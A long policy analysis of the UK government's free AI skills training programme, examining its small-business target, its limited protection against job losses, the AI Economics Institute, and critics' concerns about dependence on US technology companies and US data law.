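The SME goal is less ambitious than it sounds. SMEs account for about 60% of private-sector employment, or around 17 million people including owners and the self-employed. That is half the workforce, but the goal reserves only a fifth of the training for them. If the programme trained 2 million people in SMEs and 8 million elsewhere, it would reach about one in eight SME workers and almost half of everyone else. The government said "at least" 2 million, so the programme could train more, but it could also meet both targets and leave SMEs further behind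 than they were before.

Barnsley and TechLocal are too small to add visibly to the 2 million, but the December package could supply a useful part of it. Most will have to come from ordinary online courses, promoted by bodies that business owners already listen to, such as the Federation of Small Businesses and ICAEW.

### Whether training protects jobs

In the government's launch announcement, Euan Blair, the founder of Multiverse, which sells AI training, called such training "the best possible insurance policy" against automation. He may be right for an individual worker, but the argument gets weaker as more people take the same course.

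Suppose the letting agency has three administrators, and AI cuts the time their work takes by a third. The owner can use the spare time to manage more properties, or can dismiss one of the three. If only one of them uses AI well, she is the safest, but the badge protects none of them if they all have it, and the training lets the agency manage with two people sooner. A course can affect who keeps a job without changing how many jobs there are. The agency would keep all three administrators only if demand for its services grew or the owner chose to keep them anyway.

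The risk also varies by occupation. According to IMF estimates used in the government's January assessment, about two-thirds of UK workers are in occupations with tasks that AI could perform or improve. For 35% of all workers, AI is more likely to help them than replace them because of factors such as personal responsibility or how serious a mistake would be. Another 32%, nearly 11 million people, are in jobs where AI is more likely to take over the tasks. This second group includes much clerical work, and the foundation courses mostly teach letters, summaries and administration. Clerical workers who take these courses may become faster at tasks that their employers will soon need fewer people to do.

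The assessment found some signs of falling demand for workers in jobs exposed to AI. UK job adverts fell by 38% between 2022 and 2025 in the most exposed occupations and by 21% in the least exposed, according to the consultancy McKinsey. In 2024 the number of people aged 16 to 24 in computer programming dropped by 44%. But interest rates rose over the same period, which hit finance and technology hard. Hospitality, where AI can do little of the work, accounted for 53% of UK job losses between October 2024 and August 2025. A separate British study found that the drop in adverts for exposed jobs had disappeared after about 20 months. The officials reasonably concluded that the pattern was consistent with an effect from AI but did not prove one.

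If AI is the cause, short courses are a poor remedy for the people affected first, because graduates can't use new skills in jobs that employers aren't advertising. At the launch, Mike Clancy, general secretary of the trade union Prospect, warned that cutting junior and graduate jobs now could leave employers short of experienced people later, as Markson reported in *New cross-government AI and Future of Work Unit launched* (2026). Clancy asked for a national workforce plan and for workers to have "a real voice" in how AI is introduced. He did not criticise the courses, and he accepted a seat on the government's expert panel.

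The union GMB (2026) was harsher. In a report to its members on organising, it warned that more good jobs could be lost or moved abroad because industrial and skills policy lacked measures for workers. Its criticism was of the government's whole approach, which includes the free courses.

Reports of the launch quoted Roa Powell of the Institute for Public Policy Research (IPPR) more than any other critic. Capital FM's *Govt offers UK adults free AI training for work*, a republished BBC report, quotes her as saying that skills for the age of AI "can't be reduced to short technical courses alone". Her comment was about the range of skills workers need, not redundancies. IPPR addresses jobs in a separate warning of a public backlash against AI, where it proposes changing taxes and subsidies to favour firms that make workers more productive over firms that automate their roles. Its associate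 director, Carsten Jung, said policy was focusing on the speed of AI adoption and neglecting where it leads.

IPPR's proposal addresses the letting agency owner's choice, which no course for the administrators can do. It would be hard to put into practice, because the same software can replace a worker at one firm and nobody at another, and a tax official would find it difficult to tell the two purchases apart. BT's contribution to the December package, for example, offers small firms half-price use of an AI receptionist that answers calls day and night. It could replace a person at a dental surgery, but for a plumber who misses calls while working, it replaces nobody and may bring in business.

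Sharron Gunn, who heads BCS, the professional body for IT, welcomed the training but thought workers should not have to do all the adapting. Gunn wanted company boards to understand AI well enough to question executives' decisions about it. Those decisions will affect jobs more than workers' skill with chatbots will.

### The government's reply

Ministers have never claimed that the courses will save every job. They tell critics that other bodies will watch for job losses and help departments respond. The government set up the first of these, the AI and the Future of Work Unit, inside DSIT in January. Its expert panel included the economists Daniel Susskind and Diane Coyle, Naomi Weir of the Confederation of British Industry, Clancy, and Abby Gilbert of the Institute for the Future of Work (IFOW), a research organisation.

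A research review led by the economist Christopher Pissarides had already called for such a unit, and a minister for the subject, in January 2025, according to IFOW's *Building government capacity for the future of work* (2026). IFOW hosted the review and was pleased with the result, so it is not neutral, but the government adopted both recommendations within about 18 months.

In June, after less than five months as a separate body, the Unit became part of the AI Economics Institute, a joint research organisation of the Treasury and DSIT. Its chair is Simon Johnson, a Nobel Prize-winning economist at MIT and former chief economist of the IMF. The institute's main jobs, according to the UK government's *Introducing the AI Economics Institute* (2026), are to collect and analyse evidence on AI's economic effects and to model what might happen next. It will use data from LinkedIn and from companies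 that have agreed to describe how they use AI and support their staff. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Microsoft have also promised to cooperate.

The 33 organisations that signed the data agreement include Rolls-Royce, HSBC and Vodafone, but hardly any small firms. Business associations such as the British Chambers of Commerce may partly make up for this. If they don't, the institute will learn most about employers that already have training departments and least about the letting agencies and care providers that are hardest for the programme to reach.

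The merger also changed the Unit's role. In January Kendall had promised that the Unit would bring departments together behind "a plan of practical help and support". The institute only supplies evidence, and departments decide what to do with it. A plan for people who lose their jobs would now have to come from ministers, most plausibly from Dearden as Minister for the Future of Work.

On 24 October, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) promised more money, £10 million a year, for research into how AI will reshape jobs and industry and how the country should prepare. A month later, in UK Parliament's *Labour Market* (2026), Western told MPs that the Budget had given the institute an extra £23 million. This is probably the same money, since £23 million would cover a little over two years at that rate, though neither document links the two sums. It is a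 small part of a package that Koopman (2026), in *Healey vows AI will not 'leave workers behind' in £600m Budget package*, put at more than £600 million. The AI Security Institute received an additional £120 million.

Research can help target later support, but it does not retrain or pay anyone. When Catherine Fookes asked in November how the government was monitoring AI's effect on graduate and entry-level jobs, Western cited the institute and then the free courses, TechFirst, new apprenticeships and work placements for young people. The placements address Clancy's warning most directly, because they give young people experience that a course can't. Westminster Brief's *Office for National Statistics Labour Market Data* records a weaker answer given earlier in the Lords. Asked for research on the future of graduate work, a minister began with the free courses and said they had "already upskilled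 1 million workers", although that figure was a count of courses.

So far the Unit and the institute have published more plans than findings. The January assessment reviewed other people's research. In June the institute added its introductory paper and a research prospectus, the UK government's *AI Economics Institute (AIEI)* (2026). The prospectus addresses one criticism from Parliament. According to Westminster Brief, Lord Pitkeathley complained in February that nobody in government seemed to have tested a scenario in which AI destroys jobs much faster than it creates them. The institute now plans to model a range of outcomes for jobs, prices and public finances, including different ways the economy might adjust.

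Neither body appears to have published results from any such modelling by early December, or the regular updates on hiring, wages and AI use that the Unit said in January it planned to produce. The delay matters because the technology is advancing faster than the research. The assessment reported that the length of tasks AI agents could complete in fields such as coding was doubling about every seven months. At that rate, the length would now be more than two and a half times what it was when the assessment came out.

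## Relying on US technology companies

US companies supply nearly all the teaching that leads to the AI foundations badge. The 14 courses on the January 2026 list total 37.5 hours, and The Pygge found that only 30 minutes of that came from a British company, Sage. Ministers say that the UK should depend less on foreign technology, and critics argue that AI Skills Boost works against that aim.

### Where the partners come from

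Seven of the 11 founding partners have their headquarters in the United States and three in the UK. The other, Accenture, has its legal headquarters in Dublin, but its shares trade in New York and many people treat it as American.

| Headquarters | Founding partners, June 2025 | Companies that joined in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Amazon, Google, IBM, Intuit, Microsoft, Salesforce, SAS | Cisco, Cognizant, Pax8 |
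| United Kingdom | Barclays, BT, Sage | Multiverse |
| Ireland | Accenture | None |

The Pygge counted nine American founders and two British ones, which is wrong even if Accenture counts as American. The column also attributed the £140 billion estimate to the partners' own calculations, which in fact produced the number of course completions. Its point about the four companies that joined in January is sounder. Multiverse is the only British one, and much of its backing comes from American investors.

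US companies supply a smaller share of the full catalogue than of the badge courses. Microsoft, Google and Amazon supplied 137 of the more than 590 listings that Patel counted, or about 23%, but more than half of the free ones. The share of training that people take with US companies is unknown because DSIT never published completions by company. Barclays and BT train large workforces of their own.

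The *New Statesman* first reported that American businesses provided all 14 badge courses, then corrected the article the same day to include Sage. Sage's course was on the original list, so Carmi and colleagues were wrong when, two weeks later, they described the courses as exclusively American. The error makes little difference to their argument, since Sage provides just over 1% of the teaching time.

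### The argument about dependence

*The UK government's AI skills programme betrays UK workers*, published in Computer Weekly in February 2026, is the most detailed attack on the programme's reliance on US companies. Ten people signed it. Five of them also wrote the article in Tech Policy Press, so the two pieces are not independent. These five are Tania Duarte, founder of the non-profit We and AI; Elinor Carmi of City St George's, University of London; Mark Wong of the University of Glasgow; Susan Oman of the University of Sheffield; and Tim Davies of the campaign group Connected by Data. The other signatories were Bruna Martins, Ismael Kherroubi Garcia, Cinzia Pusceddu, Dylan Orchard and Steph Wright.

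Before the free courses existed, the group asked the government to support AI literacy for everyone, using materials independent of any one company. It made the request in an open letter of 8 July 2025, led by Connected by Data. The group says DSIT and the Department for Education agreed to a meeting and then withdrew the offer. It was drafting a second letter in February. Some of the signatories run organisations that work on AI literacy and could benefit if the government funded more of it.

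Their argument has five premises:

1. US companies write much of the training.
2. The courses teach people to use those companies' own products.
3. Habits that people form early make it costly to switch later.
4. Dependence on US companies exposes British users to US law and to decisions made in the United States.
5. UK bodies could have provided the training instead.

The course list supports the claim about who writes the training, at least for the badge courses. The claim about products is harder to check, and critics make it about all 14 badge courses without examining each one. Nobody seems to have published a review of which tool each exercise uses and whether a learner could do it with another, though a researcher could complete all the courses in about a week.

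Much of what a beginner learns with one company's tool should carry over to another's. A clear request for a letter about a broken boiler works in Google's Gemini, Microsoft's Copilot or OpenAI's ChatGPT, and all three can invent a legal rule that sounds convincing. Knowing how to find the privacy settings carries over less well, because each company puts them in a different place. Skills England's benchmark names no products, so a course could teach all six skills with two rival tools, but the benchmark doesn't require that.

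The critics' evidence on early habits comes from schools. Carmi and colleagues quote a slide from US court documents about Google's efforts to get its software into classrooms: "You get that loyalty early, and potentially for life." The slide is good evidence of what someone at Google hoped for, but it doesn't show how the pupils behaved as adults. A short course for a 45-year-old is also very different from years of using one system at school, and adults can try a rival chatbot in a few minutes, often for free.

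Organisations find it much harder to switch. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Rewiring the state* (2026) listed "vendor lock-in", or difficulty leaving a supplier, as one of four barriers to better digital government. The MPs named Palantir, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business among the suppliers the public sector depends on. Frédéric Geraud de Lescazes of Google Cloud made a similar complaint to a French parliamentary inquiry in May 2026, saying that unfair practices by older companies trap customers, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 44* (2026). Google has less than 10% of the French cloud market, so it would gain from easier switching.

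A course could be the first step towards this kind of lock-in, although neither inquiry was about training. Suppose everyone at the letting agency learns on Copilot. The owner buys Copilot licences because the staff already know it, and the administrator builds her rent reminders with Microsoft's automation software. Two years later, a British company offers a cheaper tool. Staff could learn it in an afternoon, but someone would also have to rebuild and test the reminders and move the agency's records.

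Most of that cost comes from what the agency built after the course. The course matters only if it made the owner more likely to choose Microsoft. No study has measured that effect for adults on short AI courses. The effect would probably be greatest in small firms that have not yet chosen an AI tool, which are also the firms the government most wants to reach.

### US law and the data workers share

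The critics' main evidence about US law is a misattributed quotation. In Computer Weekly, Duarte and the other signatories say Microsoft has admitted that "US authorities can compel access to data held by American cloud providers", wherever the data is. The technology news site Fudzilla attributes those words to Mark Boost, chief executive of Civo, a cloud company that competes with Microsoft. Boost was commenting on Microsoft's evidence to the French Senate.

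Microsoft itself made a narrower admission when senators questioned Anton Carniaux, the director of public and legal affairs at Microsoft France, on 10 June 2025. PPC Land's *Microsoft can't protect French data from US government access* reports that he could not guarantee under oath, as they asked, that French citizens' data would never go to US authorities without France's explicit agreement. According to heise online's *Not sovereign*, he added that such a transfer had never happened, but that Microsoft had to comply with valid American requests.

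Boost's description of the law is broadly right. The CLOUD Act, which the US Congress passed in 2018, allows American investigators to demand data from a provider even if it stores the data abroad. However, Microsoft's *The CLOUD Act* says investigators need a warrant or court order to get the content of an account, and must persuade a judge that the account is likely to contain evidence of a crime. It adds that providers can challenge requests that conflict with foreign law.

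Microsoft says it hands over content belonging to foreign business customers in only 0.008% of the demands it receives, or four in every 50,000. Corine de Bilbao, president of Microsoft France, testified in May 2026 that the company had never disclosed a French public-sector customer's data to a foreign authority. Neither assurance covers people who use free personal accounts.

A 2019 agreement between the UK and the United States gives British users some extra protection. It bars the United States from using direct requests under the agreement to target people or businesses in the UK, but an American court can still issue an ordinary warrant to an American company.

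The CLOUD Act matters little to people taking a course, because a course provider may hold their names, email addresses and test results, which would rarely interest an American prosecutor. Using only British courses would not remove the AI Skills Hub's exposure to US law, because the Hub also depends on a US company, Invision, which hosts learners' data in Europe.

The law matters more once a trained worker puts other people's information into AI tools. If the letting agency's administrator pastes a tenant's complaint into an American chatbot, a US court could order the company that runs it to hand the complaint over. The risk would be the same if a British college had taught her to use that chatbot. Switching to a British chatbot might not remove the risk, because the CLOUD Act can apply to foreign companies that do business in the United States. A course can help most by teaching her what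 not to paste, which fits under the benchmark's skill on risks.

Losing access to a tool could affect far more workers than a warrant would. After US restrictions involving Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, *US Anthropic restrictions dent UK tech sovereignty ambition* (Saran, 2026) concluded that Britain could not rely on its allies. In July, a parliamentary committee cited recent American restrictions to make a similar point about research, according to *UK scientists at risk of losing AI access ‘at a whim’* (Times Higher Education, 2026). Commercial services also break down. *Tech bosses warn chancellor UK risks surrendering to foreign AI giants* (Koopman, 2026) reported that, according to the trade body UKAI, a Google Cloud outage in the autumn had affected banks, businesses and courts.

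Training could reduce or increase the damage from such a loss. A worker who has practised with two chatbots can switch to the other the same day, sooner than someone who knows only one company's menus. Requiring exercises in more than one tool would therefore be more useful than requiring British authors.

### Rights, negotiation and the choice not to use AI

The critics' second argument is that the programme trains people to be workers and customers but leaves out what they need as citizens. This argument would still apply if every partner were British, because British companies that sell AI have as little reason as American ones to teach people when not to buy it.

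The table compares what Carmi and colleagues say is missing with the text of the benchmark.

| What the critics want people to learn | What the benchmark includes |
|---|---|
| Whether to use AI at all | When to rely on AI and when to use one's own judgement, because AI can be inaccurate |
| Their rights | Privacy and safety settings, but no legal rights |
| How to negotiate over the use of AI | Nothing |
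| How to use AI for their own and their community's benefit | Tasks at work |

The benchmark mainly considers accuracy when it discusses not using AI. The critics have broader reasons, such as the effect on the environment or on other people's jobs, and they want workers to have some say in whether to use it. These omissions are consistent with Skills England's aim of describing the skills needed to use simple AI tools. But the government calls the offer AI training for all, and AI can affect workers who never use it.

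The framework for workers that FutureDotNow produced with DSIT goes a little further, warning that what people share online may "influence algorithmic decisions about you". This recognises that AI can be used to make decisions about workers, as well as being a tool they use themselves. However, the task covers being careful about what they share, not challenging a decision.

Ten minutes would be enough to teach the administrator about her rights and where to get advice, such as a union or Acas, the public body that advises on disputes at work. UK data protection law allows people to contest a significant decision that a computer has made about them without meaningful human involvement, and to ask for a person to review it. She could use that right if the agency's software automatically cut her bonus because of a low performance score.

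At its summit on AI adoption in June 2026, the UK government said workers should have a say over how AI is introduced where they work. They can use that say better if they know what to ask, such as what data a system collects and who can overrule it. Employers might reasonably object that they give staff paid time to learn practical skills, but the government's commitment weakens that objection.

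In 2021 the AI Council, a group of outside experts that advised the government, had already recommended public education about AI that went beyond technical skills. The critics also cite opinion surveys, but less carefully. Carmi and colleagues report an Ada Lovelace Institute finding that 84% of the public fear the government will put its partnerships with big technology companies before the public interest when it regulates AI. The Computer Weekly article gives 84% as the share of people who feel excluded from decisions about AI and mistrust key institutions. If both figures come from one survey, the second description is much too loose. Either way, widespread distrust doesn't show that a course on rights would reduce it.

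### What the companies bring

The partners already had courses and people to take them. techUK had long argued for better use of the training businesses offer. Google says it has trained 1.2 million people in Britain since 2015. SAS works with 120 academic institutions in the UK and has promised apprentices free access to its software and learning materials, according to statements published by the UK government. A government-commissioned introduction to chatbots would have duplicated many existing lessons.

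Using existing courses was also fast. The founders reported a million completions less than eight months after Starmer announced the partnership, though much of that training might have happened without it. By comparison, UKRI took about five months from inviting bids for the Hub to the start of PwC's contract, before anyone had built anything. Parts of a newly commissioned public course might have been out of date by the time it opened.

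Ministers say the partners deliver the training at no cost to the government. If the companies charged even £10 a person, training 10 million people would cost £100 million, 25 times as much as the first website contract. Big companies can afford to give lessons away because each extra online learner costs them very little and some learners become customers.

The companies also get a government mark on their courses, which they can't buy through advertising. Many of them have other business with the state. The Pygge cites figures from Tussell, a company that tracks public spending, showing that the UK government has spent more than £10 billion over the past decade with US companies on the partner list. That money paid for goods and services other than the courses, but it gives those companies a commercial reason to be helpful and makes independent checks on what they teach more important.

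Relying on free courses also limits what the government can demand. A department that buys a course can use the contract to require, for example, an exercise in a competitor's chatbot or a lesson on employment rights. Officials can refuse to approve a free course, but they have less power to insist on changes.

### What ministers say about dependence

Duarte and the other signatories call Kendall's January speech contradictory. They point out that she said AI was too important for Britain to rely wholly on other countries for it, especially in defence, finance and health, but then promoted the use of technology from abroad.

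Kendall's definition of sovereignty helps explain how she could hold both positions. In a letter to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, Kendall (2025) described sovereign capability as having the infrastructure to develop and run AI at home, and British AI companies that can compete with established ones. The letter listed up to £500 million for a Sovereign AI Unit, £250 million for computing and up to £100 million to buy AI hardware. It did not mention who teaches workers to use AI. A country could therefore meet this definition while relying on Google to teach beginners.

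The definition omits customers, which British AI companies need as well as computers. If introductory courses make workers more familiar with American products, the government may be helping competitors of the companies it invests in. The size of this effect is as uncertain as the effect on habits.

By June, ministers were putting more emphasis on British suppliers. *Liz Kendall's speech to London Tech Week* noted that five companies controlled 70% of the world's AI computing power and said the UK needed more control, but that sovereignty "isn't about isolationism". The £100 million for BridgeAI was meant to match British companies with British AI. Synthesia, a London company that makes AI-generated videos, signed an agreement to help DSIT with its workforce training plans.

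The government followed this with a £1.1 billion AI sovereignty plan, including £750 million for a national supercomputer and British chips. Neil Thacker of the security company Netskope said in SC Media UK's *Breaking Down The UK Government’s AI Sovereignty Plan* that the goal was to reduce dependence, not to cut the country off from foreign companies. Alwin Magimay of PA Consulting added that businesses would remain dependent if the most capable models stayed under foreign control, even if those models ran on British computers.

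In October 2026 HM Treasury announced a further package that it said would cut the UK's dependence on other countries. Narayan said, "We cannot afford to rely entirely on technology built overseas." The package included £60 million more for the Sovereign AI Fund, chip design in Edinburgh and a centre in Manchester to develop AI talent. It also included up to £200 million in credits from the American companies OpenAI and Anthropic for a new laboratory working on biological threats.

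UKAI, which represents more than 270 AI businesses, told the Chancellor two days later that the government still had no strategy to connect its schemes. Its chief executive, Tim Flagg, warned that Britain could become a "vassal state", according to Koopman. UKAI's members would probably gain from more spending on British AI, but its complaint applies well to the training programme, because one part of government is paying to reduce reliance on American AI while another recommends American courses. Ministers do not appear to have explained publicly how the two policies fit together.

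### Courses made by public bodies

Duarte and the other signatories say that established national providers of data and digital training, which they don't name, bid for the Hub and lost to PwC. A different winner would not have produced a British set of courses, because UKRI's contract excluded course writing. The government would have had to commission publicly made training separately.

Finland has shown that a public course can reach a large audience. The University of Helsinki and the Finnish technology company Reaktor launched Elements of AI in 2018, aiming to teach the basics to 1% of Finns, or about 55,000 people. In late 2019 the Finnish government offered to pay for versions in all the EU's official languages, at a reported cost of about €1.7 million. More than a million people worldwide have since signed up.

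The course explains how AI works and what it may mean for society without selling a product, so it answers some of the critics' objections. But sign-up figures do not show how many people finished the course, which carries two European university credits, nominally more than 50 hours of study. The original version came out four years before ChatGPT and did not teach people to write instructions for a chatbot. The UK's target is also far higher, at around 15% of its population.

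The Open University is the most obvious British candidate to write something similar. It teaches about 200,000 students a year and runs OpenLearn, a website with free short courses, some of which lead to digital badges. At the launch, ministers compared AI Skills Boost with the university but did not name it as a partner. It could supply lessons that don't depend on any one company, but its website, like the Hub, would struggle to reach people who never look for a course.

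Colleges are better at reaching those people, but they would struggle to teach enough of them. Colleges and other providers in England taught 365,530 adults in essential skills courses between August 2025 and April 2026. If they added the same number of AI learners every nine months, they would need more than 20 years to reach 10 million. Face-to-face teaching is also expensive, perhaps several hundred pounds a person for support like that in Barnsley. It makes more sense for people who would not manage an online course alone.

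Writing a public online course would cost much less. If the government spent £5 million on writing one and keeping it up to date until 2030, that would be £5 each for a million learners, or 50p each for 10 million. At that price, the government could afford both a public course and the companies' courses. The partners would still be useful for their contact with employers, which a university or college could not quickly replace.

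*Navigating AI sovereignty* (2025), from the University of Cambridge's Bennett School, suggests combining the two by keeping partnerships with big technology companies but requiring the companies to share knowledge and develop projects jointly. Current agreements mainly give Britain access to the companies' technology. For AI Skills Boost, the companies could let colleges adapt their lessons, and the Open University could write a short module on workers' rights and on choosing between AI tools. The government could then require that module for the badge, whichever company's course a learner took.
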